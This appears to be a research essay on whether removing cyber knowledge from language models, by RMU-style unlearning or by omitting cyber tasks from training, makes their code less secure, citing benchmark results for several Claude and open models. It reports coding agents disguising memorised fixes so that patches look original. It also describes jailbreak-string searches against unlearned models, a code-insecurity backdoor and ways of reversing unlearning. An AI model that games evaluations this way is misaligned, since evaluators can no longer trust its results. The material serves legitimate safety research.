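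These proofs are weaker than the word suggests because they assume that an attacker can choose any `n` and that the computer multiplies in 32 bits. On a typical 64-bit system, C does this multiplication in 64 bits, and the value above no longer wraps. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the detector. However, they built attacks for seven selected findings, and six worked, including memory corruption and an SQL injection that extracted every record. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, flagged none of the 90 proven cases they gave it. The study doesn't show whether CodeQL misses real overflows or applies a less strict standard.

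In a smaller test with 50 requests and five models, Blain and Noiseux added an instruction to follow security best practice and guard against integer overflow. The average flaw rate fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or by about two programs per model. Mistral Large's rate fell by 12 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose slightly. Memory flaws hardly changed, although integer overflow is one of their main causes. Kabanov's plain request for secure code had a similarly modest effect on newer models. A reminder had a larger effect in Patir and colleagues' tests, where it raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's CWEval SecPass from 60.5% to 72.3%.

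### Can the models see the flaws?

Blain and Noiseux then gave 89 of the proven flawed programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models flagged 70 of the 89, or 78.7%. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o flagged 12 of 18.

This is good evidence that the models could discuss such flaws, but it probably overstates how well they could detect them. Every program in the test was flawed, so a model that labelled all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. A fair test would have included safe programs to measure false alarms.

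*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) included secure programs as well as insecure ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed programs that were known to be insecure, it named the vulnerable statement first 70% of the time. It was much worse at telling insecure programs from secure ones, flagging only 21% of the insecure programs while wrongly flagging 12% of the secure ones. The 21% figure may be too pessimistic, because some of the security tests enforce limits that the request never mentions and that no reviewer could infer from the code. Still, recognising a flaw in code that someone has singled out is clearly easier than finding it among working programs.

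The self-review test also used old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Newer models write better code. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed a security test, compared with 24–60% for 11 open models. However, the two newer models did only 80 short tasks, and recent models did far worse on the larger SusVibes tasks.

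### Why knowledge goes unused

One proposed cause is the training data. Blain and Noiseux point out that most C code on the internet reserves memory without checking for overflow, so a model that has learned to continue code in the usual way will also leave out the check. When asked for a security review, the model probably draws on different material, such as bug reports and security guides, which focus on the missing check.

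The second proposed cause is what training rewards. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Iha et al., 2026) argues that training favours code that runs and does what the request literally asks, and that requests usually don't mention security. As Compagna noted, insecure code can still pass its tests. Training may even discourage security checks, because a badly written check that rejects legitimate input fails a test.

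Neither explanation comes from an experiment that retrained a model with different data or rewards. The best indirect evidence is Santos de Moura and colleagues' comparison of programming languages. Some CWEval tasks load a file in YAML, a format for settings, and an unsafe loader can run commands hidden in the file. Across the 32 models, 80% of the working Python solutions were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. The Python task offers an unsafe loader, which most solutions used, while the JavaScript loader is safe by default. It seems unlikely that the models could all recognise the danger in JavaScript but not in Python. They seem to have written the easiest code that worked, which happened to be safe in JavaScript.

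A model's reasoning can also include relevant security knowledge that its code doesn't apply. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to write code that builds a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. The model's written reasoning included the fact that `#` and `?` make a prefix invalid, but its code checked only for slashes and empty text. An attacker can enter `evil.com#` to send the request to `evil.com` instead of the trusted domain, because `#` ends the part of an address that names the server. The model reviewed its draft, judged the check sufficient and delivered the code unchanged.

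Han and colleagues found similar failures in all six models they studied. Depending on the model and benchmark, 5% to 61% of the working solutions were insecure even when the reasoning had mentioned security. When a scanner interrupted the reasoning with a warning that identified the flaw, the two models tested this way usually fixed it.

Some evidence also comes from models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) compared these activations on pairs of secure and insecure programs and found a pattern that separated the two. The pattern also appeared while a model was writing code, and strengthening it could turn an SQL query built by joining strings into one with placeholders. The researchers describe the models as often "aware" of flaws as they write them, which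 goes a bit far. The pattern shows that the activations contain information about security, but not that the model could explain the flaw. The models tested were also small and fairly old.

If models write insecure code because they don't use what they know, those that check their work before answering should write more secure code. Veracode found that GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, passed 70% of its security tasks, while the non-reasoning GPT-5-chat passed 52%. The two models may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with this explanation.

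### What a loss of knowledge would change

The knowledge–actuation gap shows that security knowledge is not enough for secure code. The 2023 objection depends on such knowledge being necessary, which the gap doesn't refute, but the gap does make the predicted harm less certain. If a model can explain a memory-size overflow but leaves out the check anyway, losing the ability to explain it won't make that line any worse. A modest loss of knowledge might therefore change little in a model's first attempt at code.

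The quiz by Patir and colleagues covers rules for defenders, but a restriction would mostly target knowledge of attacks. The quiz questions closest to attack knowledge are about why breaking a rule creates a vulnerability, and on the C and C++ rules, all four main models scored lowest on these. So the evidence that models already have plenty of knowledge is weakest for the kind that a restriction would remove.

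The argument also depends on models not using what they know about security, which is less true of better models. If Claude Opus 5 avoids the tested flaw in 94% of its working programs, it may be using knowledge that GPT-4o had but rarely applied. A restriction that would have been harmless to GPT-4o's code could then make a newer model's code less secure. But the improvement could also come from habit, in which case removing the knowledge would not make the code less secure.

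The clearest risk is that a restriction makes the model worse at reviewing code. Suppose that 56 of every 100 programs contain a flaw, and that the model reviews them all and fixes every flaw it finds. If it finds 79% of the flaws, about 12 flawed programs remain. If a restriction cuts this to 50%, 28 remain. The 50% is invented, and real reviews also raise false alarms, but the calculation shows how a restriction could more than double the number of flawed programs that users receive without making the model's first drafts any less secure.

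Weak models recognise flaws poorly and can fail to pick out the secure programs among those they write. Rahman and colleagues had models choose the most secure of several programs for the same task, by picking the one the model would change least in a security review, after allowing for changes of style. When Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B chose among its own programs, in sets that contained both secure and insecure ones, it picked a secure program 50% of the time, worse than the 56% expected from random choice. A much larger model from the same family picked a secure program from the same sets 84% of the time. The larger model is better at many things besides security, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of security knowledge.

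*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) found that larger models also repaired flaws more reliably than smaller ones. In 16% of all repairs, the model removed the unsafe code but didn't replace it with the necessary protection. Some of these repairs deleted a weak password hash and stored the password as plain text.

A model's ability to recognise flaws only helps if something triggers a review. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, gave three older models programming questions that contained vulnerable code but didn't ask about security. The models warned about the vulnerability in only 12.6% to 40% of cases. The ability to recognise flaws may therefore make little difference to a developer who never asks for a review, but it could matter more than the quality of the first draft to one who has an agent check every change before release.

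## Erasing cyber knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is a cleaner way to test how security knowledge affects code than comparing a large model with a small one. A researcher can erase security knowledge from a model and compare it with an untouched copy to see what else changed. Since 2024, several teams have erased this knowledge, mostly from small open models, and then tested which questions the models could still answer.

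### A stand-in for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of this work uses. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy", and its cybersecurity part, WMDP-Cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge, such as reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. A model with a low score probably can't help an attacker much, but a model with a high score may still be unable to carry out an attack.

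The questions follow the stages of an attack. The largest group, 1,242 questions or 63% of the test, covers finding vulnerabilities and preparing exploits, including reading unfamiliar functions and dissecting network packets. Only 182 questions, or 9%, concern what an attacker does after getting in. Careful programmers also need the knowledge in the largest group, so a method that pushes the score down to chance has probably affected some knowledge used in ordinary coding.

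Li, Pan and colleagues saw part of this problem, warning that unlearning cyber knowledge could harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggested giving the original model to approved security professionals and the unlearned one to everyone else. That would help penetration testers, but not a web developer who has never applied for special access and whose code still ends up on the internet.

### How RMU works

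The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for "Representation Misdirection for Unlearning". A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token. RMU changes the weights of a few early layers so that the activations become useless on hazardous text and stay the same on other text. It has four steps:

1. Collect text to forget. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for phrases such as "fuzzing tutorial", "binary exploitation" and "firewall bypass". A language model then rated how detailed each passage was about attacks, and they kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10.
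2. Collect text to keep, in this case Wikipedia articles.
3. Store a frozen copy of the model and pick a random direction $u$, a list of numbers with length 1.
4. Train the chosen layers to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\operatorname{avg}\,\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{text to forget}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}\,\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{text to keep}}$$

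Here $h(t)$ denotes the activations on token $t$ in the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ denotes those in the frozen copy. The number $c$ sets the size of the disturbance, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training preserves the activations on the text to keep. The researchers used $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model from 2023.

Suppose each token's activations were two numbers instead of thousands, and the target $c\,u$ was $(3.9,\ 5.2)$. A token in an exploit tutorial has the activations $(1,\ 0)$. Its share of the loss is $(1-3.9)^2 + (0-5.2)^2 \approx 35$, and training lowers this by moving the activations towards the target. If the activations of a token in a Wikipedia article drift from $(2,\ 1)$ to $(2.1,\ 1)$, the squared change is only 0.01, but multiplied by 1,200 it adds 12 to the loss. So training can move the activations on hacking text a long way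 while barely changing those on Wikipedia text.

After unlearning, the model's later layers receive roughly the same large, meaningless activations for any text about hacking, so they can't compute a sensible answer. The researchers tried to get around this with an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply. On a question about a browser exploit, the search succeeded in under 50 steps against the original version of Yi-34B, a larger open model, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

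Li, Pan and colleagues chose Wikipedia as the text to keep because text close to the forgotten subject could teach some of it back. They had also collected text on databases, operating systems and web development for this purpose, but RMU worked better without it. With only Wikipedia to keep, the loss does little to protect knowledge about code. A model keeps its knowledge of secure coding only if its activations on that subject differ enough from its activations on hacking tutorials. Some of the search phrases make an overlap likely. Fuzzing, for instance, means feeding a program random input until it crashes, and developers do it to their own software.

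### Damage near the target

RMU looks precise on the headline numbers. It lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to chance. General knowledge, measured with the 57-subject MMLU exam, fell one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. The researchers also erased hazardous biology knowledge in the same run, so erasing cyber knowledge may not have caused that drop.

The exam's computer security questions give a much worse picture:

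| Model | WMDP-Cyber (%) | All of MMLU (%) | College computer science (%) | Computer security (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 50 → 49 | 65 → 45 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 63 → 57 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 64 → 67 | 80 → 58 |

Zephyr lost half of its above-chance accuracy on computer security questions, and Yi lost nearly two thirds. Li, Pan and colleagues say that RMU "unlearns too much", since they had meant to keep general computer security knowledge. The computer security and computer science tests have only 100 questions each, so the small changes in computer science could be noise, but the drops of 20 to 38 points in computer security are too large to be noise.

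This damage would hardly have shown in the overall MMLU score. If every subject counts equally, losing all 65 of its points in computer security would have lowered Zephyr's average by only about one point. The damage would not have shown in the computer science score either.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, compared 11 unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. Five of them show the range:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber (%) | All of MMLU (%) | College computer science (%) | Computer security (%) |
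|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 44.0 | 58.1 | 50 | 65 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 24.7 | 15 | 24 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 26.7 | 57.6 | 46 | 32 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 49 | 45 |
| PGU | 32.5 | 57.8 | 50 | 62 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 58.3 | 51 | 68 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the model less likely to produce the hazardous text. Used alone, it lowered the model's overall performance to chance. Adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on text it was meant to retain preserved almost all of the general score, but the computer security score still fell from 65% to 32%.

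The last two methods are more encouraging for defenders of restrictions. Both use the directions in which the two goals, forgetting and keeping, would push the model's weights. PGU removes the part of the forgetting step that would disturb what the model should keep. AGTAO penalises conflicts between the two goals and tries to revive the erased knowledge during training so that the model learns to resist such attempts. It lowered the WMDP-Cyber score to chance with no loss in computer security. If this result holds up, the damage to knowledge near the target comes from crude methods, and unlearning can avoid it.

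However, the three-point gain in computer security amounts to only three questions. The RMU row matches the 2024 results exactly, so it probably comes from a model whose biology knowledge had also been erased, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to RMU. A computer security exam also tests mostly facts. A model can know that ransomware is a type of malware, the 2024 paper's example of knowledge worth keeping, and still miss a memory-size overflow.

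Newer work still mostly follows the 2024 set-up. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that removes more of the targeted knowledge than RMU and preserves slightly more general knowledge, on both Zephyr-7B and the even smaller Phi-1.5B. The paper again uses Wikipedia text to represent the knowledge the model should keep.

Side effects can also appear in unexpected subjects. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to three small models and compared their activations on ordinary text before and after. They looked for patterns that had weakened, had a language model describe each in a word or two, and checked whether the descriptions matched the exam subjects where scores had dropped. The matches were 92% to 98% accurate, against 47% for random picks. GPT-4o did much worse when asked to guess the affected subjects from their similarity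 to the erased material. Further training on text that strongly activated the affected patterns partly reversed the damage. A developer could use the same method to look for weakened patterns related to input validation, although labels like "religion" or "statistics" are probably too coarse for that.

### Erased or out of reach

Li, Pan and colleagues found that someone who has the model's weights can reverse the effect of RMU. When they trained an unlearned model further on the hacking text, its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They suggest that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". This is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download, but code security depends more on when the model can use the knowledge that remains.

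RMU's loss function suggests that the method would harm security reviews much more than first drafts of code, though this is a prediction and not a measured result. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations on text that resembles hacking material. A request for a login page doesn't resemble that material, so the activations may stay close to normal and the model may write the same code as before, with the same flaws. A request for a security review does, and words like "overflow", "attacker" and "exploit" could disrupt the activations just when security knowledge is most useful. Even an instruction to guard against integer overflow might make the code worse.

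*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works this way by design. It sorts the hazardous text into clusters by topic and stores a typical pattern of activations for each. When a request arrives, a small separate model compares it with the clusters. If the request is similar enough to any of them, the method turns the main model's activations away from the stored pattern; otherwise it does nothing. With this method, Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and its general knowledge score fell from 58.9% to 58.1%.

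The method leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to a classifier than to unlearning, except that a request that opens the gate gets a confused answer instead of a refusal. Its effect on programmers depends on how often their requests open the gate. The researchers measured a false alarm rate of about 1%, but in a test about forgetting fictional authors, where unrelated requests are easy to recognize. A request to check a file parser for memory errors is harder to distinguish from a text on exploiting file parsers.

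### Unlearning insecure code

The experiments so far removed text about attacks. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead removed flawed code, hoping the model would write safer code. ShayBenMoshe raised a similar possibility in 2023 when discussing what to leave out of training data.

The researchers took 1,916 samples of insecure code from CyberSecEval, covering eight programming languages and 50 types of flaw. They first trained CodeLlama-7B on the samples, mixed with about nine times as much ordinary code, to make sure the model had memorised them. Then they tried to make the model forget the samples.

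Their method, PROD, works on one token at a time. Suppose that a flawed sample uses the outdated hash function MD5, and that the model has just written `hashlib.` and has to pick a function. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Next token | Original model | After removing `md5` | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| `md5` | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| `sha256` | 30% | 75% | 77% |
| `sha1` | 9% | 22.5% | 23% |
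| anything else | 1% | 2.5% | 0% |

PROD sets the unwanted token's probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion. It then keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%, and trains the model towards the result. This preserves the model's ability to write plausible code, which simpler methods tend to destroy. PROD's weakness is that the model replaces the unwanted token with whatever was already next most likely. In the example, PROD makes SHA-1 more likely, although SHA-1 is outdated too.

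In a related test with copyrighted code, the older methods scored about 90% on forgetting but removed more than 60% of the model's general coding ability. Some of the models they produced refused to write code, repeated line breaks or wrote broken syntax. PROD balanced forgetting and coding ability better. In the test with insecure code, its results equalled or beat about 70% of the compared results on both measures, against about 25% for the next best method. It still reduced coding ability somewhat, and across the tasks the loss tended to grow with the length of the code to forget.

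It is harder to say whether the code became more secure. Half of the forgetting score measures how little the new code resembles the flawed original, so a model can score well by writing the same flaw differently. The other half comes from a static scanner, which reports no flaws in an empty answer. Jiang and colleagues used a separate set of general programming problems to test whether the model's code worked, so their scores don't show what share of the working code was secure. The model had also just been trained on these flaws, so some of the improvement may only undo that training.

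The result therefore gives limited support to the idea that removing bad examples helps, and it doesn't contradict the critics. Forgetting thousands of careless hash calls could make a model's code more secure, even if forgetting why those calls are dangerous could make it less secure.

### The missing experiment

None of the scores above comes from running code that a model wrote after losing its cyber knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) comes closest, with two separate experiments. In one, the researchers erased cyber knowledge from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, by training it to represent hazardous requests internally as if they were ordinary ones. Its answers on the hazardous material became much worse, while its general computing knowledge barely declined. In the other, they removed a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made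 a model write insecure code. Afterwards, the model's code was as secure as that of a model without the backdoor. Running the second experiment's security check on the first experiment's model would do much to settle the dispute.

A full version needs a better model than Zephyr-7B, which scored only 19 points above chance on WMDP-Cyber before anyone erased anything and may have had little knowledge to lose. The weights must be available, because the researcher has to change them. Commercial models with reduced cyber skill are a poor substitute, since their developers usually change many other things between versions. Qwen3-Coder-30B would be a reasonable choice, since its SecPass scores in Patir and colleagues' tests leave room to fall. The experiment would compare four versions of it:

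- the original model;
- one without cyber knowledge, using RMU with Wikipedia as the text to keep;
- one without cyber knowledge, but with text on secure coding added to the text to keep;
- one without economics, as a control.

The economics version is a control, because unlearning can make a model worse in general. If that version's code also becomes less secure, the cause is probably the unlearning procedure rather than the loss of cyber knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues have already released suitable economics texts. The version with secure coding text would show whether a more careful developer could avoid the harm. Repeating the cyber erasure at several strengths would show whether the harm grows with the amount forgotten.

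Each version would write code for the 511 tasks in CWEval and BaxBench, once from the plain request and once with a reminder about security. If RMU reacts to security language, the reminder should help the original model more than the unlearned one. The main measure would be the secure share of working code on tasks that both versions solve. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be at least about

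$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{q/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks that both versions solve, and $q$ is the share of those on which one version's code is secure and the other's is not. If $n$ is 250 and $q$ is 20%, which are only guesses, $d$ is about 8 percentage points. Ten runs per task would lower the limit to about 2.5 points, provided that the disagreements between versions are mostly chance.

Each version should also review the same set of unlabeled programs, some flawed and some safe (to measure false alarms). Only about 60 flawed programs would be needed to detect a 20-point drop in a version's detection rate, as large as the drop in Zephyr's computer security score, even if the two versions gave different answers on 30% of them.

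## Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5: cyber skill reduced or left out in training

Anthropic deliberately limited the cyber skill of three commercial models during training, and Endor Labs has tested the code all three write. These models are much stronger than those in the unlearning experiments, but outsiders know far less about what Anthropic did to them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, whose cyber skills were so strong that the company limited who could use it. Anthropic said that during Opus 4.7's training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning it tried to lower the model's cyber skill relative to its other skills. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026), on cyber tasks.

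Anthropic has not published the method it used on Opus 4.7 or an estimate of the effect. It could have removed documents, withheld practice tasks or applied some form of unlearning, and it is unclear from the word "experimented" whether the released model includes the result. For the later two models, Anthropic hasn't defined "cyber tasks". The omission might hardly affect secure coding if the term covers only attacks, but if it also covers finding and patching vulnerabilities, the models missed practice that a careful programmer could use. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news summary, lists Opus 5's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

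### Cyber skill rose anyway

The best evidence that Opus 4.7's cyber skill was reduced is a drop of about 11 tasks out of 1,507 on CyberGym, which could easily be chance. In this benchmark, a model gets a rough description of a known vulnerability in an open-source project and has to write an input that triggers it. Opus 4.7 solved 73.1% of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved 73.8%, according to the news site gentic.news. The site notes that the Opus 4.6 score is a revised one, so it is the right one to compare.

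A flat score is still a little surprising, because Opus 4.7 was much better at programming. The news site The Decoder reports a rise from 53.4% to 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Gentic.news calls the flat CyberGym score a policy choice. That is plausible, since stronger models later scored higher, which shows the test had room for improvement. But scores sometimes stall between versions without anyone intending it. Opus 4.7 also did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on a web-search benchmark, and Anthropic had no reason to hold that skill back.

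Most of the other figures come from two system cards, the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. All of them are for models running without classifiers, so they show the cyber skill the models had after training.

| Model | CyberGym (%) | OSS-Fuzz: any flaw found (%) | OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | Firefox: full exploits (%) | ExploitBench (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 73.1 | – | 0 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
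| Opus 4.8 | 78.8 | 38.5 | 0 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Opus 5 | – | 79.4 | 4 | 52.4 | 10.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1 | 76.7 | 12 | 70.8 | 9.9 |
| Mythos 5 | – | 80 | 13 | 88.4 | 10.8 |

OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's own test, named after a Google project that tests open-source software with random input. The model gets one of about 830 starting points in real software, with no hint about where to find a flaw. It earns a partial score for causing a memory error and the full score for taking control of the program. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine and has to turn one into a working exploit. ExploitBench is a similar test using 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it awards up to 16 points for steps toward an exploit.

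Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes it as slightly stronger than Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks overall. The two were about equal on OSS-Fuzz, though Opus 4.7 got further on its best targets. Opus 5 improved much more, producing full Firefox exploits at six times the rate of Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had left cyber tasks out of both models' training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes this rise to general capability improvements. According to a report in The Decoder about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also sees attack skills emerging as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy. A model that can trace data through unfamiliar code, run experiments and recover from mistakes already has many of the skills an attacker needs.

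The institute also tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended ones. The model completed one such attack from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. On CyScenarioBench, another test of multi-stage attacks, Opus 5 scored 33.7% and Mythos 5 scored 47.0%, but Anthropic ran only nine of the benchmark's challenges.

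So neither approach made a model that is bad at cyber tasks in absolute terms. At most, Opus 4.7 did not improve on the previous release, and Opus 5 ended up behind Mythos 5 on some tasks. These three models may have lost very little security knowledge, so they are limited evidence about the critics' argument, which concerns code written by a model that has lost such knowledge.

### Secure coding over the same releases

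Endor Labs tested Opus 4.7 within hours of its release. In *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records*, Haynes (2026) reported that SecPass rose from 7.8% for Opus 4.6 to 22.9% for Opus 4.7 in the Cursor harness, and from 8.4% to 20.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. On these figures, the first Claude model with deliberately reduced cyber skill was also the first model to exceed 20% on SecPass.

In June, Endor Labs found that it had been scoring some tasks incorrectly. Under the old rule, a patch passed if the number of failed tests was within an allowance for tests that fail for unrelated reasons. In a task from the image library Pillow, a patch that failed two tests passed because the allowance was three, even though one of the two was the task's only security test. Other patches failed when they should have passed. Compagna replaced this rule with one based on the security tests specifically,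 and also stopped counting memorised fixes.

The table gives the scores before and after the correction.

| Harness and model | April: FuncPass / SecPass (%) | Secure share (%) | June: FuncPass / SecPass (%) | Secure share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Opus 4.6 | 84.4 / 7.8 | 9 | 84.9 / 11.2 | 13 |
| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | 91.1 / 22.9 | 25 | 79.9 / 18.4 | 23 |
| Cursor, Opus 4.8 | – | – | 75.4 / 20.7 | 27 |
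| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 81.0 / 8.4 | 10 | 78.2 / 10.6 | 14 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 87.2 / 20.1 | 23 | 76.5 / 16.8 | 22 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | – | – | 73.7 / 14.5 | 20 |

The correction roughly halved the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. SecPass rose by 7 points instead of 15 in Cursor, and by 6 instead of 12 in Claude Code. These gains are still about two to three times the 2–3 point uncertainty that Endor Labs gives for its scores. The secure share also rose in both harnesses, so the gain didn't come only from writing more working code.

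SecPass did not clearly change between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, rising by four tasks in Cursor and falling by four in Claude Code.

Part of the original gain came from memorisation. The June audit confirmed 22 cases of cheating by Opus 4.7 in Cursor and 24 in Claude Code, and most of these were apparently memorised fixes. Opus 4.6 had no confirmed cases in Cursor and 11 in Claude Code, all using fixes from the project's history or the web. In April, Haynes listed four newly solved security tasks, including one from plone.namedfile, a file-handling library. Compagna's June example of a memorised fix came from the same library and included a copied comment about which file types a site may display, but Compagna doesn't name the model that wrote it.

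Each of these memories is of a fix for a publicly known vulnerability, which is close to the material that ShayBenMoshe wanted to filter out in 2023. Whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7 evidently didn't remove all such material from what the model had learned.

Opus 5 did much better than its predecessors. In Claude Code, it scored 73.7% FuncPass and 32.4% SecPass, so about 44% of its working solutions were secure. According to a summary of Compagna, in *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, it securely solved nine tasks that no other pairing of model and harness had.

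The size of the jump from Opus 4.8 is uncertain because Endor Labs had changed its rules again. During the Opus 5 tests, Compagna noticed agents writing a memorised fix early on and then altering it until the final patch looked original. The audit now checks the sequence of edits as well as the final patch, which disqualified four of Opus 5's secure solutions. A stricter audit can only lower a score, so it can't be why Opus 5 scored higher. The number of scored tasks probably didn't change either, since the June percentages also correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 179. But Endor Labs had said in June that future runs would use revised tasks, which could raise or lower scores.

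Counting the memorised fixes doesn't change the ranking. Compagna reports that Opus 5 would then have a SecPass of 46.4% and a FuncPass of 92.2%. Opus 4.8 scored 23.5% in Claude Code before the June correction.

### Attack skill and secure coding came apart

Secure coding and attack skill did not always improve together across these models, which suggests that secure coding does not depend closely on attack skill. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the CyberGym score was flat while SecPass rose by more than half. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, CyberGym rose by almost six points and full Firefox exploits rose from 3 to 22 in 250 attempts, but SecPass barely changed. Only Opus 5 improved a lot on both CyberGym and SecPass.

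Comparisons between models from about the same time also suggest that attack skill and secure coding are only loosely connected. The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 as good at attacks as Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Opus 4.8. Yet in the Cursor harness, under the June rules, 28% of GPT-5.5's working solutions were secure, compared with 27% of Opus 4.8's. The two companies train their models differently, so GPT-5.5 may have had an unrelated weakness in secure coding that cancelled out an advantage from its attack skill.

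Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model that Anthropic also says it did not optimise for cyber tasks, allows a comparison within one company. It completed no exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, against 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Its code was at least as secure as Opus 4.8's. *Sonnet 5 vs Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) reports a SecPass of 19.6% for Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, which means that about 23% of its working solutions were secure. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 14.5% and 20%.

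In the same article, however, Compagna found that Claude Fable 5 wrote secure code more often than Sonnet 5 in both harnesses, after excluding timeouts and memorised answers. Fable 5 is much better at cyber tasks, but it also differs from Sonnet 5 in many other ways, so this doesn't show that attack skill caused the difference.

These few comparisons are all between whole models. They count against the idea that any loss of attack skill soon leads to worse code, but they don't rule out a weaker link, or one that matters only for certain flaws. SusVibes is entirely in Python, where memory errors of the kind in OSS-Fuzz are rare, so a model that had become worse at preventing memory-size overflows in C could score just as well on it.

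### The missing unrestricted twin

The obvious argument for the defenders is that Anthropic restricted Opus 4.7 and its code became more secure, so the restriction did no harm. The trouble is that a new version differs from the old one in many ways. The observed change is the sum of two effects:

$$\Delta\text{SecPass} = \underbrace{G}_{\text{everything else that changed}} + \underbrace{R}_{\text{the restriction}}$$

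For Opus 4.7 in Cursor, the sum is about 7 points. If $G$ was 7, the restriction had no effect. If $G$ was 10, the restriction reduced the improvement by 3 points, but users still saw a gain.

There are good reasons to expect a large $G$. Opus 4.7 was better at programming in general, and Anthropic said it devised ways to check its own work before reporting back, which could also catch security flaws. Haynes suggested that Anthropic might also be "investing in security-aware training". If Anthropic taught the model secure coding while holding back its attack skill, holding back that skill could have made its code less secure without the scores showing it. But the scores would also be evidence that a developer can make up for that loss, which would matter more to users than the loss itself.

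The scores do make a very large harm unlikely. If the restriction had eliminated a third of the secure solutions that Opus 4.7 would otherwise have written in Cursor, an unrestricted Opus 4.7 would have scored about 27.6%, well above the best score on the June leaderboard, GPT-5.5's 24.0%. It would also have gained 16 points over Opus 4.6 in a single release. In Claude Code, the previous step, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, had added about 2 points. A gain of 16 points is possible, since Opus 5 later made a jump of similar size, but it would have been remarkable. If the restriction had eliminated only a tenth of the secure solutions, the unrestricted version would have scored about 20.4%, and a loss that small couldn't be detected from the actual model's score.

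Measuring $R$ would require an unrestricted twin, a model that differs from the released one only in lacking the restriction. The twin of Opus 4.7 would be trained without the attempt to reduce cyber skill, and the twins of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 would be trained with cyber tasks included. Those tasks should replace some of the other training tasks, so that both versions train for equally long. Otherwise, the twin might write better code just because it trained for longer.

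Anthropic has not published a version of Opus 5 that differs only in having had more practice on cyber tasks, or scores for one. The Opus 5 system card mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which is more willing to answer dangerous requests but presumably had just as little practice on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 doesn't provide this comparison either, because it is a separate model.

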